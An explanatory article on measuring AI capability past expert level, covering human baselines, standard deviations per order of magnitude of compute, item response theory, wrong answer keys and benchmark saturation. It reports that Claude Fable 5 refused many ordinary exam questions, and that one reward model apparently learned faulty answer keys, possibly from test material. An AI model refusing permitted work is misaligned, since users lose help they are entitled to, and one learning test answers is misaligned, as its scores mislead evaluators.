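# Measuring AI Ability Beyond the Best Human Experts

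## What would it mean to measure ability beyond the best humans?

Researchers track what AI systems can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might be a few hundred physics questions with an answer key, where a system's score is the share it gets right. Running two systems on the same benchmark shows which one does better on it, and running every new model gives a rough history of progress. People write most of these tasks, supply the correct answers and decide what counts as a good answer. That worked well while the systems were clearly weaker than the people. The best systems now match or beat specialists on many tests that specialists wrote, and it isn't obvious how to measure ability beyond that level.

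A score of 70% could be poor on one test and excellent on another, so researchers often add a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people gets on the same benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes how to make one (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the range of human cognitive skills). A large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The paper recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school.

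Actual baselines are often much less thorough than this, where they exist at all. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports from a standard toolkit for testing AI models that read images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for the people. This is a serious gap, because a person given a minute per question is a very different baseline from one given an afternoon.

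Once a baseline of experts' scores exists, an AI's percentile can be found by counting how many experts scored lower. If 94 out of 100 did, the AI is at the 94th percentile of that group. Choosing the group is harder. OpenAI's model GPT-4 became known for reaching the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a later analysis in which the same score was at about the 69th percentile of everyone who sat the exam, but at the 48th of those who passed it.

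On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, specialists in the relevant field average about 70 percent. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the leading models at 85 to 88 percent. Those models beat the average specialist, but we can't tell from the average whether they beat the best one, because it doesn't show how widely the specialists' scores vary.

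### Percentiles and standard deviations

Percentiles work well for measuring ability up to the level of top experts, but not beyond it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale that ranks systems against adults who have the relevant skill. It compares English writing, for instance, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile of that group and "Expert" at the 90th. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the next level is the 99th percentile, and the last is a system that outperforms 100 percent of humans. The scale has no level above that, so a system slightly better than the best person alive would get the same rating as one that was enormously better.

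The standard deviation (SD) has no such limit. It measures how widely the members of a group spread around the middle. If ability in a profession follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, every percentile corresponds to a certain number of SDs above or below the median. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, works this out for an imaginary profession of 2 million people.

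| Percentile | SDs above the median | Approximate rank among 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 84th | 1 | 300,000 |
| 98th | 2 | 50,000 |
| 99.9th | 3 | 2,700 |

Each step down the table adds one SD but overtakes fewer people than the step before. At 4 SDs the rank is 63, and 5 SDs is just above the best person in the profession.

On a normal curve, about one person in a billion is at least 6 SDs above the median, so a profession of 2 million would contain such a person on roughly one Earth in 500. For 7 SDs, it would be one Earth in 400,000. These figures assume that ability still follows the normal curve at levels where there is nobody to check it on. Redwood Research guesses that human variation reaches its limits somewhere around 7 to 9 SDs above the median. Beyond that point, a score in SDs would extrapolate the formula and would not correspond to any possible person.

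### Effective compute, and the number in dispute

The other half of the question is about what goes into an AI system. Developers measure training in compute, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, and they count its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so going from 10^24 to 10^26 operations is an increase of two OOMs.

Raw compute understates progress because training methods also improve. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a new method needs 10^24 operations to do what used to take 10^25, the developer gains one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute without more hardware. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated this effect from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between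 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data, with both inputs counting for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Halving every eight months is a little under a threefold gain per year. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a factor of three for algorithms. They multiply it by 1.5 for better hardware per dollar and by 2.5 for growing investment, which gives 11.25, and round down to ten. On that estimate, which they call conservative, effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year.

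One OOM of effective compute may not be a fixed quantity. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the algorithmic gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from just two changes: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a new balance between model size and training data known as Chinchilla scaling. The benefit of both depends on the size of the training run. If that is right, the same invention is worth a different multiple of compute in a small run than in a large one.

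Combining the two units gives SDs per OOM, which is how much ability, in human standard deviations, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds. Redwood Research guesses about 1.2, in addition to being able to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, but says the figure is really "a bit above 1" with huge error bars. This number is easy to interpret within the human range, where one OOM would lift a system from the median of a profession to about the 88th percentile, and a second to about the 99th.

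Takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. Most of it happens above the level of top experts, so forecasting it requires an estimate of how many SDs of ability each OOM adds in that range. Redwood Research expects about 6 OOMs in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, that would take systems from just below the best humans to about 6 SDs above them. At a quarter of that rate, they would end the year only about 1 SD above.

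Definitions of superintelligence also depend on a scale that does not yet exist. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, on nearly every kind of mental work. Recognising one would require a scale that extends three times as far above the median as the best humans do. Genewein and colleagues include benchmarks that keep working past expert level in the research that forecasters need, and say that designing a practical benchmark of this kind for general ability is an unsolved problem.

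### Three ways for a human-made test to run out

People often say that AI has "outgrown" human tests. The phrase covers three separate things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A test can be too easy to show who is best. When every child in a class gets twenty out of twenty in spelling, the teacher can't tell who spells best. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, points to contest mathematics and programming, where AI systems get perfect scores on the hardest tests that humans sit. Some humans get perfect scores too, so the scores can't show whether an AI equals those humans or is far better. Test designers show this with an item response curve, which plots the chance of a right answer against ability and flattens at high ability. Harder questions would help if somebody can write them.

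After an AI system has beaten every human on a test, the test still works and the raw score can keep rising, but the score can no longer be expressed by comparison with people. Similarly, a sprinter who has beaten everyone alive still gets a time from the stopwatch but has nobody left to rank against. A better choice of unit can delay this problem but not prevent it. Romero and colleagues propose grading questions on a logarithmic scale by the share of the world's population that could answer them. If each level means that ten times fewer people succeed, then with about eight billion people in the world, the scale ends just short of level ten, where only one person can answer.

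Comparing the AI with groups extends the range further. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. This definition is clear enough, but it is useless as a human baseline because nobody will run a ten-year study with that many experts.

Finally, there may be no one able to mark the answers, as when a pupil hands in an essay in a language that no teacher at the school can read. This limit is the most treacherous of the three because it can push a score down as ability goes up. Manheim gives the example of a medical scan showing a cancer that no human can see. The doctors who made the answer key marked the scan as healthy, so an AI that spots the cancer scores lower than one that misses it. The patient's diagnosis a year later could correct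 the answer key, but only if someone goes back to check.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They list these as separate conditions: humans can no longer reliably write questions hard enough for the best models, they cannot practically verify a reference answer, they cannot feasibly judge a whole solution, and they may lose the ability to tell a hard question from a badly posed one. In the last case, a low score could mean either that the models are weak or that the questions are broken. The paper uses the term "post-comprehension regime" for when one or more of these conditions hold and the usual benchmarks no longer measure any significant improvement at the frontier.

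The "one or more" matters because a test can reach one limit before the others. On school arithmetic, the questions ran out while millions of people could still do the sums and mark them. On GPQA Diamond, models passed the average specialist while still scoring below the maximum. A computer can split a very large number into prime factors, which no person could do by hand, but checking the answer takes only multiplication, so the work can still be marked when no person can compete. The scan is the reverse case, because marking fails on that one image even if the AI is a worse radiologist than most on all the others.

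These problems need different remedies. Making an exam harder helps if everyone already passes it, but not if too few people can mark it. A better answer key could help with the marking, but the exam would still be too easy if everyone already passes.

### What a full test is evidence of

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each benchmark with the statistical noise in the scores. On the resulting index, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The paper deliberately leaves human performance out of the definition, because a benchmark may still separate models that have reached human level.

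A saturated benchmark fails to measure further progress. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms will show 150 for a man who weighs 160, and will still show 150 two years later when he weighs 190. AI scores that level off at 97 percent can hide improvement in the same way. As Akhtar and colleagues put it, top models can become statistically indistinguishable "even if substantive differences remain". If the questions were sound, near-perfect scores may well be good evidence that the systems have mastered the task being tested, but they are not evidence that progress has stopped.

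Benchmark scores in the high nineties also aren't evidence that progress continues. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that models saturate benchmarks so quickly because they are mastering knowledge that humans have already defined and can verify, and that they would improve more slowly beyond it. These scores are therefore consistent both with AI quickly surpassing the best experts and with AI slowing down at their level.

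## Why does a test stop telling systems apart near the top?

Equal gains in ability add fewer and fewer points to a test score as the item response curve flattens. The curve comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of testing people. In its simplest version, the chance of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp is the exponential function, and ability and difficulty share one scale. A system whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. One unit further up it has a 73 percent chance, and five units up a 99.3 percent chance. Each unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. That adds a lot of points when the odds are even, and hardly any when they are already 150 to one.

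### A worked example

Suppose two systems take a test of 198 equally hard questions, the same number as in GPQA Diamond, and the second system is one unit more able than the first.

Their scores will be a little noisy, because a system with a 73 percent chance on each question won't get exactly 73 percent of 198 questions right. The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, which for a score p on n questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If the first system scores 50.0 percent and the second 73.1 percent, the standard errors are 3.6 and 3.2 points. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.7 points. The gap is 23.1 points, or 4.9 standard errors, and statisticians usually ask for about two before they call a difference real.

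The table repeats the calculation for more able pairs on the same test.

| Ability above the questions' difficulty | Scores | Extra right answers | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50.0% and 73.1% | 46 | 4.7 points | 4.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 95.3% and 98.2% | 6 | 1.8 points | 1.65 |
| 5 and 6 | 99.3% and 99.8% | 0.8 | 0.7 points | 0.6 |

The difference in ability between the two systems is the same in every row, with the second system ahead. The noise shrinks towards the top, but the gap between their scores shrinks faster. In the last row, the better system leads by less than one question on average, so the two will often tie and the weaker one will sometimes score higher.

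A longer test would help, but the number of questions needed rises steeply. By the same formula, about 32 questions are enough to separate the first pair by 1.96 standard errors. The second pair needs about 280 and the third nearly 2,000, and each further unit of ability multiplies the number by about 2.7. Harder questions would separate the systems with far fewer. If somebody could write 198 questions that were five units harder, the third pair would have the figures now in the top row of the table.

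Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so they flatten more gradually than this one. Comparing two systems question by question also removes some of the noise, since both answered the same questions. Neither helps much once both systems get nearly everything right. The formula is otherwise fairly realistic near the top. The research group Epoch AI gives a standard error of 2.6 points for a model that scored 84.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, and the formula gives almost the same figure.

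### Guessing and wrong answer keys

The simple curve runs from 0 to 100 percent, but scores on a real test often can't. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a longer version that adds a floor and a ceiling:

P(correct) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope measures how sharply a question separates weak systems from strong ones, and the floor accounts for guessing. On a question with four options, a system that knows nothing still gets about 25 percent. With that floor, the first pair in the table would score 62.5 and 79.8 percent instead of 50.0 and 73.1, which narrows the gap from 23 points to 17.

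Psychometricians added the ceiling in 1981 to allow for careless slips by able people. AI benchmarks need one for a more serious reason, which is that some of their answer keys are wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the keys on the 198-question test, about ten, are wrong. A perfect system would give the true answers to those questions, be marked wrong on all ten, and score 95 percent, which becomes the ceiling. The third pair from the table would then score about 94.4 and 94.8 percent, and by the same formula the gap between them would fall from 0.6 standard errors to 0.2.

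Wrong answer keys can also rank a worse system above a better one. Say the perfect system gets 188 out of 198. A weaker one misses three of the sound questions but gives the "expected" wrong answer on four of the ten bad ones, and finishes with 189. It might match those wrong answers by guessing, by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, or by having seen the answer key in its training data.

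### What audits of answer keys have found

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) audited MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. The experts asked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, then whether the answer key gave that option. Where they could, they traced the question to its original source. Some faults were clerical. In college chemistry, for instance, software had split long questions in the wrong place, so the end of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared.

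"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49 percent of MMLU questions contain errors, but the errors are spread very unevenly. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on the full virology sample with 60 percent, while the largest Llama 3.1 model placed 16th with 57 percent. On the sound questions alone, Llama scored 93 percent, which tied it for first among ten leading models, and Claude scored 91 percent. This reversal is fragile because only 43 questions were sound, so the two-point gap amounts to a single question.

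There is less evidence for GPQA, and some of it is second-hand. According to the benchmark tracker LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the Diamond questions are invalid, which would put the ceiling at around 95 percent. *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, from Daily News, describes an independent researcher's check of GPQA and two other tests. Top models reached about 98 percent after the researcher removed the bad questions. If that result holds up, faulty questions explain much of the plateau in the low nineties. However, the 12 percent in the title is the highest figure across the tests, not the rate for GPQA Diamond.

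Models also seem able to score slightly above the estimated ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 96.3 percent on GPQA Diamond on the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Perhaps fewer than 5 percent of the questions are invalid, or perhaps models sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed question, which is easy enough if the question is merely ambiguous. Either way, the test can no longer rank the leading models. The highest-scoring model from another developer, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is one point behind, a difference of two questions or about half a standard error. Another evaluator, Vals AI, has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because it is saturated.

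Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many fields, shows why difficult tests are especially prone to these errors. Its reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organisers later invited the public to report errors and had students from top American universities solve a sample of the questions. Estimates of the error rate for the biology and chemistry questions still range from about 18 to 30 percent, depending on how the checkers treat disagreement between experts.

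In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. Subject experts judged each question and answer, and several leading AI models attempted each question eight times to flag suspicious answers in the key. Reviewers then passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for the faulty ones, producing 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved, mostly because the reviewers lacked the right expertise or the question depended on unstated conventions.

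The 73 percent figure is not an error rate, because some repairs changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and unresolved questions may be sound. The corrections still raised GPT-5.2's score from 33 to 43 percent on the whole exam, and from 14 to 52 percent on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Models' attempts at the questions helped to flag faults, so the corrections may somewhat favour the answers models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

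### When errors change the order

Correcting the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam raised every model's score but left their order the same, apart from breaking one tie. Other audits had similar results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed 12. Scores rose, but according to Backlist's repost of the announcement, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the rankings stayed broadly similar. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor checked the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions without seeing the tested models' answers. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and changed the order only by separating two tied models.

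Wrong answer keys distort rankings less than their number might suggest, as long as the systems' scores are far apart. The seven models that Zhai and colleagues list scored between 20 and 40 percent on the original exam, and an error that lowers all their scores by about the same amount doesn't change their order. But near the ceiling, where two questions can separate first place from third and ten or more may be faulty, the order depends on which systems happen to match the wrong keys.

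Wrong answer keys show up in the item response curve because stronger systems do worse on those questions than weaker ones. Land and Bikel use this to find them. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and fitted two curves to each question, one with a ceiling of 100 percent and one with a ceiling of zero. If the second curve fits better, agreement with the key falls as ability rises, and the key is probably wrong. A review done mostly by another AI model found that 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious questions were mislabelled. Land and Bikel assumed that the keys for GPQA Diamond were right, because checking them takes specialist knowledge. This makes the method hardest to confirm on specialist tests, where it would be most useful.

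A high score on a test with faulty answer keys partly measures how well a system has learned the mistakes. The same data included one suspicious high scorer, a reward model, which is a model trained to grade other models' answers. It agreed with the faulty keys 78 percent of the time, against 38 percent for similar models. Land and Bikel think it may have trained on the test material or on data shaped by it, but they can't tell which.

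### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues also measured lost separation, and found nearly half of 60 language benchmarks saturated. They call a benchmark saturated only when the leading models' scores are indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, they call it stagnation. Stagnation may come from a weakness that all current models share, and a new kind of model can spread the scores out again. Their slides give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

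Their saturation index is exp(−r²), where r is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart, and 0.7 or above counts as high. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five spanned 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22. If the three pairs in the worked example were the first and fifth models on a leaderboard, their indices would be 0.19, 0.82 and 0.97.

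The exact count of saturated benchmarks, 29 of the 60, is not very reliable because it depends on how the formula treats test size. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions to keep a few very large tests from dominating, so a 198-question test counts as if it had 14. Using the full number leaves the benchmarks in much the same order, but only 18 percent of them stay in the same one of five saturation bands, and fewer count as saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, whose makers regularly add new questions, got an index of 0.99 with its top models at about 79 percent, which looks like stagnation by the study's definition.

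Akhtar and colleagues also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, language, answer format and who wrote the questions. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those older than five years. That difference is modest and not statistically significant on its own. The researchers suspect that developers gradually tune their models to familiar tests, but their data can't establish the cause, and the explanation may simply be that older tests were written for weaker systems. Larger tests were less saturated, as expected from the worked example, although this is partly because the saturation index divides by the standard error.

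Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. But secrecy shouldn't be expected to stop scores from flattening near the top, because a hidden question is just as easy as a public one for a system whose ability is five units above the question's difficulty. Multiple-choice tests saturated about as often as tests with free-form answers. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable only because they were newer.

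Who wrote the questions seemed to matter more. Tests that experts put together were less saturated than others of a similar age. Some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the leading models after years of use. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the crowdsourced tests in the sample were older on average and the fully synthetic ones were too recent to judge.

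## How long have harder expert-written tests lasted?

When models score near the maximum on a test, researchers usually write a harder one, and they were doing this well before ChatGPT. Top models outscored people on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year. They reached human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gave this history as a reason for making MMLU, the 57-subject test. They thought its breadth would make it "an enduring and informative goalpost".

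The table covers MMLU and three later, harder tests. "Near-ceiling" means within a few points of the highest score that seems possible, given that some answer keys are wrong.

| Test and release | Question writers | Human baseline | Best first AI score | Latest score | Release to near-ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, September 2020 | Students, using free online sources | 89.8% (an estimate) | 48.9% | 90.2% (2025) | About 4 years |
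| GPQA, late 2023 | Specialists in the sciences | 65% to 81.2% | 39% | 96.0% on Diamond (September 2026) | Under 3 years |
| FrontierMath, November 2024; Tier 4, 2025 | Mathematicians | None for the full set | Under 2% on the first problems | 97.6% on Tier 4 (September 2026) | Under 2 years for Tier 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, early 2025 | Nearly 1,000 academics and other experts | None | 13.4% | 60.9%, or 65.0% with tools (September 2026) | Not reached |

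The tests that started out hardest didn't last longest. Models took about four years to saturate MMLU, although the best one began with nearly half the answers right. They could solve almost nothing in FrontierMath when it came out, yet they saturated its hardest tier in less than half that time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Four tests are too few to establish a trend, though, and Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit the pattern of the others.

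### How the scores rose

MMLU has 15,908 questions, many from practice material for exams such as the American medical licensing exam. Questions that models could already answer were not removed. The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and the largest scored 43.9 percent. UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other question-and-answer tests, scored highest, at 48.9 percent.

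Forecasters underestimated how quickly scores would rise. In 2021, people competing for prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind expected 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023. DeepMind's Gopher had reached 60 percent by December 2021, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), published three months later, reported that Gopher's successor, Chinchilla, scored 67.6 percent, passing the 2023 forecast more than a year early. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023. Over the next two years, the best scores rose by less than four points, and AI companies stopped reporting them, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

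GPQA's scores followed a similar curve. Its makers filtered questions with people instead of models. The Diamond set keeps the 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 39 percent in late 2023 and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7 percent in December 2024. Scores rose nearly 49 points in about a year, but the next eight points took until September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 percent in a comparison by the software company Vellum. The item response curve predicts a slowdown like this near the top, even if ability keeps rising at the same speed.

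FrontierMath showed how quickly a test can stop being useful. On Tier 4, its hardest set of problems with known answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0 percent and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6 percent (The Next Web, 2026). The odds of a right answer rose from about five to one to about forty to one in one generation of models. OpenAI called Tier 4 saturated in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI now keeps a separate FrontierMath set of problems that nobody has solved.

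### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam tried to ensure difficulty by requiring contributors to test every question on several leading models before submitting it. Questions with a short exact answer had to stump every model, but multiple-choice questions only had to stump all but one, since one might guess correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers, who helped the organisers choose 2,500.

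This kind of filter lowers the first scores by design. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were used to filter the questions and scored between 2.7 and 8.0 percent on the finished exam. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini weren't part of the filter and scored 8.5 and 13.4 percent, although only on the questions without images. They were also newer models, so it is hard to tell how much of their lead came from the filter.

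Some of the early scores were luck. A model that gets a question right one time in ten will probably fail when the contributor tries it, so the question enters the exam, and the model still has a one-in-ten chance the next time. The organisers therefore caution against treating small changes in scores near zero as progress.

The filter also lets in questions for which the contributor's answer is wrong, because a model that gives the right answer appears to fail. Reviewers can catch these errors, but the organisers still estimate that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the public answers, so a model that answered every question correctly might score as low as about 85 percent.

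*Humanity's Last Exam* called it plausible that models would pass 50 percent on its questions by the end of 2025, but Lee gives the leading score in early April 2026 as still only 44.7 percent. Claude Mythos 5 had reached 59.0 percent by June, according to R&D World (2026), and Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 60.9 percent in September.

Humanity's Last Exam may have lasted longer than FrontierMath Tier 4 because many of its questions depend on very specific facts, including details of history and local customs, that a model can't work out by reasoning. GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on Tier 4 but only 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, about eight points behind Fable 5.1. Errors in the exam's answer key must also account for some of the missing points.

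Safeguards against misuse can also lower scores. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the model refused 9 percent of the exam's questions and scored 53 percent, which was still a record at the time. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a more extreme case on GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. The lower score is a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

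### The expert line moves

The "expert level" on MMLU, 89.8 percent, is partly a guess, though reports often treat it as a fixed point. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile human scores on the exams that their questions came from, such as about 87 percent on the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made what they called an educated guess. The combined figure describes someone near the top in all 57 subjects, and there may be no such person. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5 percent.

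Specialists did take GPQA, but their published baselines differ widely. Margondai and colleagues note that the original figure is 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes the experts themselves identified. Comparisons on the Diamond set often use a baseline of about 70 percent. One 2026 index lists the experts at 81.2 percent and the best model at 94.6 percent.

Part of this spread comes from which questions are counted. Questions entered the Diamond set only if experts did well on them, so a baseline from those same experts would be too high. Discounting the experts' careless mistakes adds another nine points to their score. That makes sense for estimating the best an expert can do, but the comparison is fair only if the models' careless mistakes are discounted too.

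Human scores also depend on who takes the test, even among people with doctorates. An organic chemist may be little better than an outsider on a question about quantum chemistry. Pay and the time allowed probably affect scores as well. People have more reason to check their work if they get a bonus for each right answer than if they get a flat fee, which gives them good reason to finish early.

The choice of expert baseline makes little difference to when models overtook the experts on GPQA, but it matters much more for the size of their lead. If scores rose steadily from 39 to 87.7 percent over about 13 months, raising the baseline from 65 to 81.2 percent delays the crossing by only about four months. Under the simple item response formula, a model that scores 94.6 percent is 2.0 units of ability above experts who score 70 percent but only 1.4 units above experts who score 81.2 percent,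 so the higher baseline shrinks the measured lead by about 30 percent.

### What a harder question costs

MMLU's makers paid nothing for their questions, though the students spent time on them. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, an average of $200 per question in the exam. But most of the accepted questions won no money, and their writers worked for the chance to be named as co-authors on the paper.

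Much of the work also went into questions that never appeared. For each question in the final exam, the system logged about 28 attempts, and about five questions reached the reviewers, who had graduate degrees in their fields. Each question they took up got one to three reviews in the first round. As models improve, more drafts fail the check, even though their writers have spent just as much time on them.

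Tests built from long pieces of work cost even more. The research organisation METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do timed tasks, so that it can compare them with AI. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a good programmer free for that long. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the research firm SemiAnalysis used 14 specialised data suppliers to make 206 tasks for GDPx, a test of professional work in fields such as chip design and law.

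Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that these costs have to keep rising. A question separates the best AI systems most clearly when its difficulty is close to their ability, so as AI improves, test makers need harder questions and better writers to produce them.

Esposito and Zhang think such writers are rare because the work takes more than deep knowledge of a field. It also requires knowing how AI systems fail, knowing how to design a test, and having judgment that can't be reduced to rules. Esposito and Zhang argue that ten thousand ordinary writers can't replace a hundred excellent ones, because the best models can already answer most of the questions that ordinary writers would produce.

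The argument that good writers are scarce is plausible, but the claim that costs accelerate is weaker. Esposito and Zhang assume in their equations that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last, and support the assumption with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. On average, they earn 15 to 25 percent more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

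micro1 makes its money by supplying this kind of labour, so it benefits if customers believe that expert judgment is scarce and worth paying for. Even if the figures are right, they compare harder and easier tasks, and they don't show the premium growing as AI improves. The premium is also fairly small. Paying an expert half as much again matters less than needing three days for a question that used to take an hour, or throwing away four questions out of five.

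Their point about who pays is more convincing. Everyone who compares AI systems benefits from a good public test, but the organisation that pays for it gets only a share of that benefit, so it will tend to spend too little. The companies that build the models have the money and a strong interest in the results. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which Epoch AI discloses. This conflict of interest is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's scores, but it can't explain all the progress, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also reached 87.8 percent on Tier 4.

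### Tests that stayed open for other reasons

A test can be hard for AI without requiring rare expertise. The ARC-AGI tests use abstract puzzles that most people can solve without special knowledge. On the second version, 62 percent of 13,405 human attempts succeeded, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, and people solved essentially every task at least once. Leading AI systems scored below 5 percent when this version came out in 2025. The makers could check the difficulty with ordinary volunteers, who are much easier to find than mathematicians.

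AI systems also quickly used up the room for improvement on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out how to solve each level. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. According to OpenAI, Astra also used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. Efficiency can show a lead over people that a count of solved levels can't, but the lead it can show is limited because every level takes some minimum number of actions to solve.

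Stricter scoring can make an easy test useful for comparing models again without adding harder questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The prompts come in families of four related versions, and the same five models scored 80.5 to 92.4 percent when they had to get all four right. Much of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The spread between the five models still grew from two percentage points to twelve.

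Tests of paid work have also been hard for AI, probably because so much has to go right in one piece of work before a client will accept it. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Freelancers had already completed all of the projects, so none was beyond human ability.

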